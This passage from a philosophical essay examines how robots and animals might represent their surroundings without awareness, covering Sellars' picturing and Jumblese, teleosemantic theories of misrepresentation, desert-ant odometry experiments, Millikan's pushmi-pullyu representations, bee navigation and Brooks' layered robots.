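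### How a style of writing can replace a predicate

Sellars calls the robot's entries pictures because of their structure, although they sound like sentences. An entry such as "The sofa is larger than the stool" does not look like the furniture it describes. Sellars was building on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which treats propositions as pictures and compares them with a gramophone record and a musical score. Both have the structure of the music without resembling its sound. In *Naming and Saying* (1962), Sellars defended the view that configurations of names express configurations of objects.

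Predicates are an obstacle to this view. "The sofa is larger than the stool" contains names for two pieces of furniture and also the words "is larger than", which look like the name of some third thing. Sellars invented a notation called Jumblese to show that a language could do without such words. O'Shea, in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, gives an example that is easy to adapt. Suppose there are only triangles and squares, and each is red or blue. Call two of them *a* and *b*. In the standard notation of logic, someone can write

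$$Ra \wedge Ta \wedge Bb \wedge Sb \wedge Lab,$$

which means that *a* is red and triangular, *b* is blue and square, and *a* is larger than *b*. In Jumblese, let italics represent a thing as red and bold type represent it as blue. Let a capital letter represent it as triangular and a small letter as square. Finally, let writing one name directly before another represent the first thing as larger. The whole statement is then

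$$A\,\mathbf{b}.$$

The five predicates are gone, and the styles and order of the two remaining names now express what the predicates expressed. Sellars thought that English works in a similar way underneath. Writing "red" next to a name gives the name the feature of having that word beside it, and this feature does what italics do in Jumblese. On this view, the word "red" does not have to name anything.

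Ordinary maps work somewhat like this. A map can represent Chicago as a big city through the large type of its name, and as northeast of Urbana through the name's position, without any words for "big city" or "northeast".

Jumblese matters for creatures without language because it shows that a system can refer to a thing and characterize it without using a subject and a predicate. A system has to do both to represent a thing as being a certain way. English speakers refer with a subject and characterize with a predicate, but Sellars considered this difference between the symbols superficial. A pattern of activity in a bird's brain might refer to a nest, and the strength of the activity might characterize the nest as full or empty. Sellars did not claim to know whether any brain works this way, which is for neuroscientists to discover.

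Sellars accepted that subjects and predicates make more sophisticated representations possible, such as those that use negation and generalization. A writer can easily state in Jumblese that a particular triangle is red, but it is much harder to see how letter styles alone could express that no triangle is blue, or that if a triangle is blue then it is small.

### Animals as map-makers

In *Mental Events*, Sellars (1981) applied the account to animals, which he described as cognitive map-makers. In his view, a state of an organism represents something only if it belongs to a system of dispositions with which the organism makes maps of itself in its environment and locates its own behaviour on them. He thought that natural selection could produce such systems, as it had in bees, and that human beings are born with a primitive one.

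Akagi finds two conditions in the paper that an animal's inner state must meet to count as a map of a place. The state must be similar in structure to the place, and it must be connected with other such states and with the animal's movements in a way that amounts to a strategy for finding the place. A paper map meets the second condition only when a person reads it and does the walking, so Sellars called it parasitical. Animals and the robot make and use their own maps, so the robot's tape is a better model for an animal's brain than a road atlas is.

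Sellars' example of an animal that represents something is a rat that has learned to leap at panels painted with triangles. He allowed that the rat has a state that functions in some ways like the human thought "this is triangular". But he denied that this alone gives the rat even the most primitive concept of a triangle. For that, the rat would at least need a tendency to move from this state to representing the thing as, say, three-sided or having pointed edges.

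He called systems like the rat's Humean, after David Hume, who had explained much of human thinking by habits of association. An animal with a Humean system can go from representing smoke here to representing fire nearby. A creature with an Aristotelian system can also represent the general rule that wherever there is smoke there is fire nearby, and so can ask whether the rule holds. As Akagi puts it, animals can infer in accordance with rules but not about rules. Only evolution and its own experience can correct an animal's habits.

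Sellars' 1960 robot seems to be ahead of the rat by this standard. Its tape contains the generalization about thunder as a separate entry, and the robot cancels that entry when the evidence goes against it. It does so automatically, and Sellars gives it no way to check whether the exception was a faulty reading, so it may not be fully Aristotelian. But it does represent a general connection, and nobody would conclude from this that it must have richer experiences than a rat. How sophisticated a system's picture is appears to be a separate question from whether the system is conscious.

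In *Mental Events* (1981), Sellars wrote that the idea of an innate, pre-linguistic ability to be aware of something *as* something is "perfectly intelligible". This is surprising because he had claimed in 1956 that awareness of sorts and facts is linguistic, which on a simple reading means that an animal without language is never aware of anything as being of a kind. O'Shea (2017), in *‘Psychological Nominalism’ and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, concludes that Sellars had carefully qualified his thesis to make room for animal cognition.

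The two statements are easier to reconcile if there is more than one way of being aware of something as something. A rat that leaps at triangles treats them differently from squares, and the state that guides the leap has some of the connections that a thought about triangles would have. But the rat cannot cite the three sides as its reason for leaping. The conceptual awareness that Sellars described in 1956 requires the ability to give such reasons, and he never credited rats with that ability. The rat's ability to classify triangles also does not imply that triangles look any particular way to it, so the passage does not settle whether the rat is phenomenally conscious.

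Still, the later view leaves animals closer to people than the earlier one did. Some of Sellars' readers have worried that it goes too far by treating causal processes in a rat's brain as if they were moves in reasoning. Akagi defends him by pointing out that Sellars had always let creatures satisfy some rules without understanding them, as bees do when they dance to direct other bees to food. Natural selection has favoured dances that follow the pattern, so a dance can in a sense be correct, although no bee can justify it. Even Akagi finds Sellars "frustratingly vague and inconsistent" on how far the comparison between a rat's states and human thoughts should go.

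### Six ways to pair three marks

If picturing is a match in structure, it may be far too easy to achieve. Suppose that the robot's tape has three marks in a row, *x*, *y* and *z*, and that the robot is in a room with a sofa, a table and a door, in that order from left to right. The table is the lowest of the three and the door is the highest. The table is also the oldest, and the sofa is the newest. There are $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$ ways to pair the marks with the objects, and each one makes the row of marks match an ordinary order in the room, by position, height or age, read in one direction or the other.

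| *x* | *y* | *z* | Order that the row of marks matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | table | door | left to right |
| door | table | sofa | right to left |
| table | sofa | door | lowest to highest |
| door | sofa | table | highest to lowest |
| table | door | sofa | oldest to newest |
| sofa | door | table | newest to oldest |

The objects do not even have to differ in height or age. For any pairing of marks with objects, a critic can list pairs of objects and define a relation as holding between just those pairs, so that the marks match it.

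The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that people can know only the structure of the physical world that causes their perceptions. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of members can have any given structure, because some relations among its members will always fit. Someone who knew only that the world has a certain structure would therefore know little more than how many things there are. Akagi raises the same worry about picturing by comparing a college football team's wins and losses with the growth of a tree in Cleveland. If the team's good seasons happened to coincide with the tree's good years for growth, the two would match, but nobody would call the tree a picture of the team.

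Sellars said in *Being and Being Known* that marks on the robot's tape need a method of projection to picture anything, and that their pattern alone is not enough. The same is true of the groove of a gramophone record, which pictures a performance only in relation to a gramophone that turns it into sound in one particular way. The robot's wiring provides the method of projection, since it determines which objects lead to which marks and which marks lead to which movements.

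Suppose someone moves the sofa to the right of the door. The robot rescans the room and now prints *y*, *z*, *x*. The objects' heights and ages have not changed but the row of marks has, so the four pairings that relied on height or age no longer give their original orders. The right-to-left pairing also fails, because it would now require the row *z*, *x*, *y*. Only the pairing of *x* with the sofa, *y* with the table and *z* with the door still gives its original order, left to right. Some other pairings now happen to fit a different order. For example, pairing *x* with the table, *y* with the door and *z* with the sofa used to give oldest to newest and now gives highest to lowest. The robot's movements point to the same pairing as the left-to-right order, since a command to go to the object marked *x* takes it to the sofa.

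The critic could switch to one of these other orders, or make up a new relation for the new arrangement. But they would have to switch again each time the furniture moved, and the robot's wiring would not correspond to any rule for doing so. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model handles the problem similarly, by using the same simple functions for every state of the room. Newman's objection is strongest against someone who claims to know *only* structure, and Sellars never made picturing a matter of structure alone.

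*Mental Events* adds the animal's goals to this answer. Sellars wrote that a symbol stands for an object if it is "the focal point of a strategy for finding" that object. Brandhoff takes this to mean that the strategy fixes the rule for reading the map. If a squirrel's inner map guides it back to its nuts, the correct way to match the map to the garden is the one under which following the map leads to the nuts.

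The robot therefore meets the requirement that a picture match its object, and does so without awareness. But its causal habits don't determine everything about the match. The mark *x* depends on the sofa, but also on the front of the sofa and on the radiation that bounces off it. We can rule out the radiation, because the robot doesn't drive towards it. But the robot drives towards both the sofa and its front, so its behaviour may never show which of the two the mark stands for. Appealing to what the robot can find also works less well for an entry about last night's lightning, since no strategy will find that. That pairing has to depend on how the entry got onto the tape and on its similarity to entries that the robot prints during storms.

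Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a large dog sometimes lies where a sofa might be, and the robot prints *x* for the dog too. If the robot's habits alone determine what *x* pictures, then *x* seems to picture anything that is either a sofa or a large dog, and the robot has not made a mistake. To call its response to the dog a mistake, we need a reason to count the response to sofas as how the robot ought to work and the response to dogs as a malfunction. Sellars' idea that selection can favour some patterns over others was a start, and Ruth Millikan later developed it into a full theory of biological functions.

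### Whether picturing does any work

Few of the philosophers who admire Sellars have defended picturing. Sachs names two important exceptions, Johanna Seibt and Jay Rosenberg, who wrote in its defence in 2007. Richard Rorty was a committed follower of Sellars for some twenty years before breaking with him. In *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’* (2018), Sachs traces the beginning of that break to Rorty's criticism of Rosenberg in 1979.

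Rorty, Robert Brandom and John McDowell kept Sellars' idea that knowledge belongs to the space of reasons but dropped his idea that inner states map the environment. On O'Shea's reconstruction, in a chapter of O'Shea and Rubenstein's *Self, Language, and World* (2010), they object that states without concepts cannot justify a belief, and that to think otherwise is to fall for what Sellars himself called the Myth of the Given. But if such states cannot justify beliefs, they seem to have no use in explaining what people know. Rorty added that the only test of whether a belief represents reality accurately is whether the believer can justify it by a community's standards. If he is right, there is no point in talking about a further match between mind and world.

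This may be a good objection to using picturing in a theory of justification, but it is less convincing against picturing in robots and animals, where the match between picture and world is used to explain behavior rather than justify beliefs. If someone scrambles half the marks on the robot's tape, the robot will start bumping into the furniture, and an engineer can explain the collisions by comparing the tape with the room. Rorty could reply that the engineer is only comparing the tape with her own beliefs about the room, which she would have to justify to other people. That is true, but the collisions don't depend on her beliefs, because they began before she had any beliefs about the room.

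Those who defend picturing disagree about what it is. Seibt rejects the idea of representation altogether. Sachs takes picturing to be a theory of the map-like representations that guide animals through their environments, and he connects it with neuroscience. He concedes that this pushes picturing and signifying further apart than Sellars wanted. In *A cybernetic theory of persons*, he interprets picturing in terms of feedback-guided cycles of behaviour, which would make it something an organism does over time rather than a static image like a photograph.

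O'Shea's defence in the 2010 chapter is more modest. He tries not to rely on Sellars' claim that sentences are pictures, which is among the doctrines Rorty and McDowell most wanted to reject. He argues that the core of the account of non-conceptual perception survives without it. That core includes a correspondence between a perceiver's inner states and the layout and behaviour of nearby objects, which is the only part of the theory that matters for a robot in a living room.

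## How a model without awareness can be wrong

Sellars' robot prints the mark *x* on its tape for the sofa and sometimes for a large dog. If nothing makes its response to the dog a mistake, the tape isn't a picture of the room, just as a tree's shadow isn't a picture of the tree.

### Why a correlation cannot be mistaken

The same difficulty faces the simplest theory of representation, that an inner state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the simple theory, the person's state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory assigns contents with an "or" in them.

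Requiring a reliable correlation between a state and a condition doesn't explain how the state can be wrong. Under Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state indicates a condition if, given the local circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began ringing them, the bell would stop indicating visitors rather than indicate them falsely. If the definition were relaxed so that the condition had to hold at least nineteen times out of twenty, any remaining case would be an exception, not an error, just as dark clouds are not mistaken when no rain follows.

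Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. On the usual account of biological functions, an organ's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function, because only pumping helped animals with hearts leave more descendants. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. So functions provide a standard that something can fail to meet, even though nobody set the standard and the heart's owner may not know about it. This approach to explaining representation is called teleosemantics.

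Dretske saw that a state's function might not settle what it represents. Some ocean bacteria, which cannot tolerate oxygen, contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so the magnets steer the bacteria into the oxygen-poor sediment on the sea floor. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent the water above. But perhaps their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they make no error.

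### What the user of a state needs

Ruth Millikan, whose work Sachs treats as a development of Sellars' picturing, addressed this problem by looking at the part of the organism that uses the state. In the bacterium, that part propels it along the line of its magnets. This kept the bacterium's ancestors alive only when the line led to less oxygen, and moving toward magnetic north did not otherwise help them. So the magnets' alignment represents the direction of less oxygen, and it misrepresents that direction when the bar magnet turns it another way.

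To apply Millikan's theory to another case, we first identify the state's consumer, her term for the mechanism or animal that uses the state, and work out the consumer's function. We then look at the past occasions when performing that function contributed to the consumer's selection, and ask how the world had to match the state for the consumer to succeed in its normal way. That condition is the state's content. Gravity was also necessary on all those occasions, but it was there whether or not the state occurred, so it is not part of the content.

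One of Millikan's examples is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes nearby beavers dive. Diving benefited their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash represents danger. Suppose there is danger on only one such occasion in ten. Diving every time could still benefit the beavers, because an unnecessary dive wastes a few seconds, while failing to dive when a wolf is near may be fatal. The splash would then represent danger even though nine splashes in ten were false. Something can have a function it rarely performs, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs although most never do.

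Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. David Papineau, who developed a similar theory at the same time as Millikan, explains in *Teleosemantics* that a call is true when the hearers' response to it would help them survive. Monkeys that hear a leopard call run into the trees, which protects them from leopards but exposes them to eagles. The calls therefore direct the hearers as well as describing the danger. Withrington reports in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that young vervets give the eagle call for many harmless birds and become more accurate as they grow up. If meaning depended on correlation alone, the call would mean something different when a young monkey made it. Millikan can say that young monkeys make mistakes, which is also how the people who study them describe it.

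### Shea's account

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, looks more closely at how the system works inside, but sets consciousness aside. A pedestrian on a busy pavement adjusts each step to the slope of the path and the movements of other people, mostly without being conscious of doing so. Shea thinks it is hard enough to explain what the internal states guiding those steps represent, without bringing in consciousness.

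His account begins with what he calls task functions. A system has a task function if it produces some outcome robustly, meaning from various starting points and despite disturbances, and if some process has stabilized its tendency to do so. Such processes include natural selection, learning from feedback, and the behaviour's contribution to keeping the organism alive. A rat that has just learned where the food is can therefore have a task function that none of its ancestors had.

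Shea then asks which relations between the system's inner states and its surroundings explain how it performs the task. The relation may be a correlation, as when a state occurs mainly when food is near, or a structural correspondence. A state represents something only if the system uses the relation and the relation explains the system's success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) stresses that structural correspondences are easy to find, which is why the second requirement matters. Even the three marks on the robot's tape had six.

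Williams' example of a correspondence that guides behaviour is the network of place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. According to several models of route planning, a rat can activate this network without moving and so find the shortest way to a goal. If someone builds a wall between two places and the connection between their cells stays strong, the rat may plan a route through the wall. An investigator can explain this failure by the connection, which no longer matches the maze. The mistake lies in how the cells are connected, since each cell may still fire in the right place.

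### An ant on stilts

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* provides a real case in which researchers caused and measured an error. These ants search for dead insects on North African salt pans, where there are few landmarks. An ant may wander more than 100 metres from its nest, but when it finds food, it runs almost straight back. It navigates by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled.

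Suppose an ant walks 60 metres east, 30 metres north and then 20 metres west. Writing each stretch as a pair of numbers, with east and north as positive, we can add them up:

$$(60, 0) + (0, 30) + (-20, 0) = (40, 30).$$

The ant is now 40 metres east and 30 metres north of its nest. The way home is the reverse, $(-40, -30)$, a distance of $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$ metres. The ant has walked 110 metres but needs to run only 50, in a direction it has never walked. Nobody thinks ants use coordinates. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes the process as an approximately trigonometric summation, in which the ant gets its directions from the sun and the pattern of polarized light in the sky.

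The ant also has to measure distance, and for a long time nobody knew how. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested the idea that it keeps track of its strides. At a site in Tunisia, they trained ants to walk along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder 10 metres away. They caught ants at the feeder, then glued pig-bristle stilts to the legs of some, cut off the legs of others halfway along the shin, and removed only the feet of a third group. They gave the ants food to carry home and put them in a parallel channel, which was longer and had no nest in it. An ant in this channel runs until it has covered what should be the distance home, then turns and searches back and forth.

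The researchers later tested the ants again. By then, the ants had returned to the nest and walked out to the feeder on their altered legs, so their strides were the same length in both directions. The table gives the typical distance at which each group of 25 ants searched for the nest.

| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward journey |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
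| Normal | 10.20 m (not altered) | |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut at mid-shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The description "the ants behaved differently after surgery" fits the first column, but it doesn't explain why ants on stilts ran too far and ants on stumps stopped too soon. It would also fit ants that the surgery had hurt or confused. It explains even less of the second column, since the ants on stilts had the same legs in both tests but overshot by five metres in one and by about half a metre in the other.

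The results make sense if each ant recorded its distance from the nest on the way out and used that record to get back. Changing an ant's legs at the feeder made the record wrong for its new legs. Changing them before the outward trip did no harm because the new legs affected both trips equally, so the errors cancelled out. On this explanation, ants with unchanged legs reached the right place because their record matched the distance, and they would have done so after many different walks.

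A critic could reply that the ant made no error, because its state may represent a number of strides, and the ant accurately took the number it had recorded. But the task function that evolution stabilized is getting back to the nest, and a number of strides is useful for this only because it normally corresponds to a distance. There is also direct evidence against the critic. *Mechanisms of three-dimensional (3D) path integration in the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis* (Wittlinger, 2006) describes how other researchers trained ants to reach a feeder over a series of artificial hills and then tested them on flat ground. The ants ran the horizontal distance of the route, not the longer distance they had walked up and down the slopes.

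The idea that ants count steps is a simplification. High-speed film showed that stilts lengthened the ants' strides by about 31 per cent, but the ants overshot by 50 per cent. Ants with legs cut at mid-shin took strides about 28 per cent shorter and stopped 44 per cent short. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the ground seems to move past more slowly when an ant's eyes are higher up, which would make the ant underestimate how far it had come. The experimenters thought this unlikely to matter much, since they had painted the channel grey and covered its floor with fine sand. But *Two distance memories in desert ants* (Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer, 2018) describes two separate odometers, one based on stride length and the other on this visual flow. The experiments are good evidence that ants keep a record of distance and that it can be wrong, though no one knows what physical form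 the record takes.

### The frog and the pellet

The frog is a harder case for philosophers. It snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually an insect, but it also snaps at a pellet flicked past by an experimenter. The frog has made a mistake if the state that triggers the snap represents a fly, or food. But if that state represents something small, dark and moving, it is accurate, even though the pellet isn't food.

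Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's brain represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all and only flies were small, dark and moving where frogs evolved, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Millikan and others replied that selection depends on causes, and that it can favour hearts for pumping blood rather than for making a thumping sound, even though every heart did both.

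That answer rules out some candidates but leaves two, food and small, dark, moving things, because the frog's ancestors got food by responding to such things. Karen Neander compared this with an imaginary gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The gene helps the antelope take up oxygen, which lets it graze on higher ground, eat better and have more young. Selection favoured the gene for the whole chain of effects. A theory of content has to choose one link in such a chain, and teleosemanticists have chosen different ones.

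Millikan held that the frog's prey-catching system represents food, because the system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped. Critics object that it also did its job only when the fly carried no fatal disease and no crow was waiting to eat the frog, and it would be silly to say that the frog represents all that. Millikan can answer that the only conditions that count are those in the least detailed explanation of the system's success.

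Neander holds that the frog represents a small, dark, moving thing. A frog's eyes and brain cannot respond to whether something is nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is not mistaken, but frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus are mistaken when they try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs.

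Paul Pietroski invented an example that supports Neander's choice. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climb keeps the kimu away from them and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents a place with fewer snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them waving a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. She points out that a tortoise can presumably think there is food ahead even though it can't see that something is nutritious.

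Withrington's forthcoming paper combines the two approaches for signals between animals. What a signal represents must have made the receiver's response beneficial, as Millikan thinks, and it must also be among the things that normally cause the sender to signal. By this standard, a signal could not represent the absence of snorf, because that absence never triggers anything. A signal can still be wrong. A fungus called *Massospora* makes infected male cicadas flick their wings as females do when they are ready to mate. Other males approach and catch the infection. A theory that counted the fungus as one more thing the signal represents would miss what is wrong with the signal.

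Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving *food*, which includes everything that mattered to selection. Some philosophers doubt there is a right answer. Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett is untroubled by such indeterminacy. Frances Egan goes further in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, arguing that no existing naturalistic theory picks out contents as fine-grained and determinate as those people assume mental representations have.

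Egan's complaint is serious for explanations of human thoughts, but it is less damaging to the claim that a frog can have a crude picture. A rain symbol over Lisbon on a weather map doesn't show which streets are wet, but it is still wrong if the whole city is dry. On all the proposals, the frog's state is wrong when a damaged frog snaps at a hand and right when a healthy one snaps at a fly. They differ on whether it is wrong when a frog snaps at a pellet. The ant's state is more determinate because the ant does more with it. The ant's behavior on stilts, over hills and along winding routes helps show whether its state represents the number of strides, the distance walked or the distance from the nest, whereas the frog's one way of catching flies doesn't show whether its state represents a fly or just something that looks like one.

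The accounts so far make content depend on a system's history. Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles creates an exact duplicate of him, Swampman, who talks and acts just as he would. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on most teleological theories his states have no content and he cannot be wrong about anything. Many people find this unbelievable. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about such cases don't reveal what representation is, just as a liquid that merely looked like water wouldn't reveal what water is. Shea's account makes the result easier to accept because it counts learning and survival as well as evolution, so Swampman could start to acquire functions soon after he started learning from what happened to him.

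### Burge's objection

Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that all these theories confuse two kinds of success. Biological functions concern the practical matters of survival and reproduction. Accuracy is a relation between a representation and what it represents, and does nothing by itself to keep an animal alive. A state that detects predators is useful because it triggers an escape, so Burge thought its function is to trigger the escape. He wrote, "Evolution does not care about veridicality" (accuracy), and concluded that there is a "root mismatch" between accuracy and biological success.

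Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, agrees that natural selection does not favour accuracy as such. But he argues that Burge also assumes something can be a biological function only if it promotes fitness *in itself*, and hardly anything does. Pumping blood would be useless to an animal whose blood carried nothing, and chewing would be useless without a stomach. Biologists call these functions because of what they contribute within the whole animal, and Graham thinks vision contributes by representing things accurately. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, also finds Burge's case for separating accurate representation from biological function unconvincing.

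Burge is right that an inaccurate signal is not always a biological failure. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail at a harmless noise, its warning is false even though its alarm system is working as selection shaped it to. Millikan doesn't need to deny this. On her theory, past successes determine what the splash represents, and a particular splash is true or false depending on whether there is danger now. Biology can therefore explain where the standard of accuracy comes from even though accuracy and biological success don't always coincide.

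According to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it, and takes perception to be the most basic kind of representing. His test for when a sensory state represents something is perceptual constancy, the ability to pick out the same feature of a thing while the stimulation from it changes. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, her image on the retina shrinks to half its height, but she doesn't appear to shrink, because the visual system has separated her size from her distance. The visual system can also get this wrong. Someone looking through a peephole into a room with a suitably slanted floor and walls may see one of two equally tall people as a giant, even though the mistake does the viewer no harm.

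This test does not require awareness, but it is much stricter than Millikan's. The bacterium's magnets line up with the surrounding magnetic field, and an investigator can explain all of the bacterium's behavior from this alignment and its evolutionary history, without calling any state accurate or inaccurate. The same seems true of the tick as von Uexküll described it. Burge would say both register information without representing anything.

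The ant is harder for Burge to exclude. Its stride length varies with its speed and load, and hills add to the distance it walks, yet its record matches the horizontal distance. This resembles constancy, because the record tracks a fact about the world despite large changes in how the ant's legs move. Burge meant his test for perception, and an ant far out on a salt pan does not perceive its nest. But if the test matters because it separates a condition in the world from its effects on the animal, the ant makes that separation without such perception.

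## Models that describe and direct at once

The ants on stilts had a wrong record of their distance from the nest, but in those experiments the record's only use was to get the ant home. A sceptic could say that it was just an instruction to run so many metres in a certain direction, and never described a distance. A bad instruction can send an ant to the wrong place, but it isn't false. If the inner states of simple creatures are all like this, they only direct action, and they fail the requirement that a picture also describe how things are.

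### The hen's food call

The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper should change what is in the bag if it is a shopping list, and correct the list if it is an inventory. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, took this example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and used it to distinguish directive representations, which the world should match, from descriptive ones, which should match the world. She then argued that many representations are both at once, and named them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

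Her simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here and eat". It helps them only if there is food where the hen is, so it also means something like "there is food here". The call can therefore go wrong in two ways. The hen may call when there is no food, or the chicks may not come when there is.

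Millikan thinks the call is more primitive than a description, a command, or the two joined together. A pure description, such as the belief that there is food by the gate, does nothing until the animal combines it with a goal, and a pure goal likewise has to be combined with facts. An animal that has either must be able to work out what to do from separate premises, and a chick presumably doesn't do this. The call just makes it run to the food. Storing a fact that has no immediate use is, in Millikan's view, a more advanced ability.

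Millikan thinks people also have pushmi-pullyu representations, which both state facts and direct action. An intention to see the dentist on Tuesday gets someone to the dentist, and it also lets them plan the rest of Tuesday around the appointment. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is describing what people do and telling the child to do it. Millikan suggests that perceiving an affordance is another case. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (2002), she held that the most primitive representations are all of this kind, and Sachs reports that by 2017 she was suggesting that non-human animals have no other kind.

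The requirement rules out states that *merely* direct, so the hen's call meets it, but the requirement is very easy to meet. "Take an umbrella" is good advice only if it is going to rain, so by similar reasoning it would also describe the weather. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if the simplest representations are pushmi-pullyus, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. The sceptic could accept this and say that the descriptive half just restates the instruction. Answering the sceptic requires a case in which a description does something that an instruction can't.

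### What bees do with a location

Millikan allowed that a bee following another's dance may mark the nectar's position on an inner map. She argued that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu. Carruthers argues in *Invertebrate Minds* that bees do more than this with what they know. He thinks their beliefs and desires are separate states that combine to produce behaviour.

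Suppose a bee has learned that there is nectar 200 metres from the hive, 30 degrees west of the sun. When it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies 200 metres in that direction. When it is at the flowers and wants to go home, it flies 200 metres in the opposite direction, $30 + 180 = 210$ degrees west of the sun. It uses the same stored location for both flights, but the direction differs because its position and goal have changed.

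Bees that start from somewhere unexpected make it harder to believe that the bee stores two instructions, one for each trip, as a critic could claim. Carruthers describes how Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them at random places some distance from the hive, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder. Then they flew in loops, as if lost, before heading straight to the hive, or straight to the feeder and then to the hive. An instruction for getting from the hive to the feeder would not take a bee to the feeder from a random place.

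In another experiment, Gould and Gould trained bees to visit two weak sugar solutions at the same distance from the hive, one on the shore of a lake and the other on a boat in the middle. When the experimenters made both solutions much sweeter, both groups of bees danced on their return. Many of the bees that followed these dances flew to the shore, but none flew out over the lake. More of them set out as the experimenters moved the boat towards the far shore, so they were not simply avoiding water. Carruthers takes this to suggest that bees check the location in a dance against what they already know about the area. If so, the dance does not work on them as the hen's call works on her chicks. Nobody repeated the experiment for many years, but Srinivasan and colleagues later got the same result while studying how bees measure distance. Researchers have had more trouble replicating some of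 Gould's other findings that support maps in bees.

Calvo Garzón, in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, objects that by Carruthers' standards plants would have minds too. That may be a good reason to doubt that this evidence shows bees have minds, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that they have descriptions. If a plant stored a fact and used it for several purposes, the claim that its state described something would be surprising but not absurd.

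### How a map without verbs can guide a rabbit

It is puzzling how a purely descriptive state could move an animal to act. The puzzle is especially acute for Sellars' theory of picturing. Sellars pointed out that a map has no words for actions such as "turn right" or "go forward", but he also held that the point of a map is to help someone get from one place to another. Koons and Sachs try to solve this puzzle.

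Their answer uses the idea of a material inference, which is good because of what its terms mean and not because of its logical form. An example is "Fido is a dog, so Fido is a mammal". Some philosophers say that this leaves out a premise, "if Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal". Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that if every step needs a premise to license it, nobody ever reaches the conclusion, because the step from these two premises needs a third, the step from those three needs a fourth, and so on. At some point a thinker has to go from one thought to the next without another premise.

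Koons and Sachs argue that the same is true of action. They imagine Isabella, who is near a cool lake, a shady tree and some wild orchids when an angry hippopotamus charges. She leaps across a moat without first having to recall a principle that she shall leap whenever a hippopotamus charges. Her concern for her own life makes the hippopotamus stand out from everything else she can see and explains why seeing it leads straight to the leap. They call this a material practical inference. Animals without language make a simpler version by association, going directly from representing a predator to fleeing.

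In one of their examples, a rabbit's map shows its burrow 20 metres north of a landmark and a berry bush 15 metres east of it. At the landmark, the rabbit runs north if it sees a fox and goes east if it is hungry. When it reaches the bush, it updates its own position on the map. The burrow is now 15 metres west and 20 metres north of the rabbit, a distance of $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$ metres. If the fox appears, the rabbit runs northwest, although nothing on the map represents running.

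Koons and Sachs conclude that a map looks purely descriptive only when we ignore its practical role. They are right that a layout the rabbit never used would not be a map for the rabbit. But their example also seems to show that a state can exist to guide action in general without directing any particular action. The rabbit uses the same map to go north or east depending on whether it is frightened or hungry, so the map alone does not direct it anywhere.

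### Robots without a central model

Robots provide the strongest practical argument that creatures can do without descriptions. In the 1980s the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots that had no central model of their surroundings. In one, the lowest layer of control steered the robot away from nearby obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, by sensing it again, than to consult a stored one.

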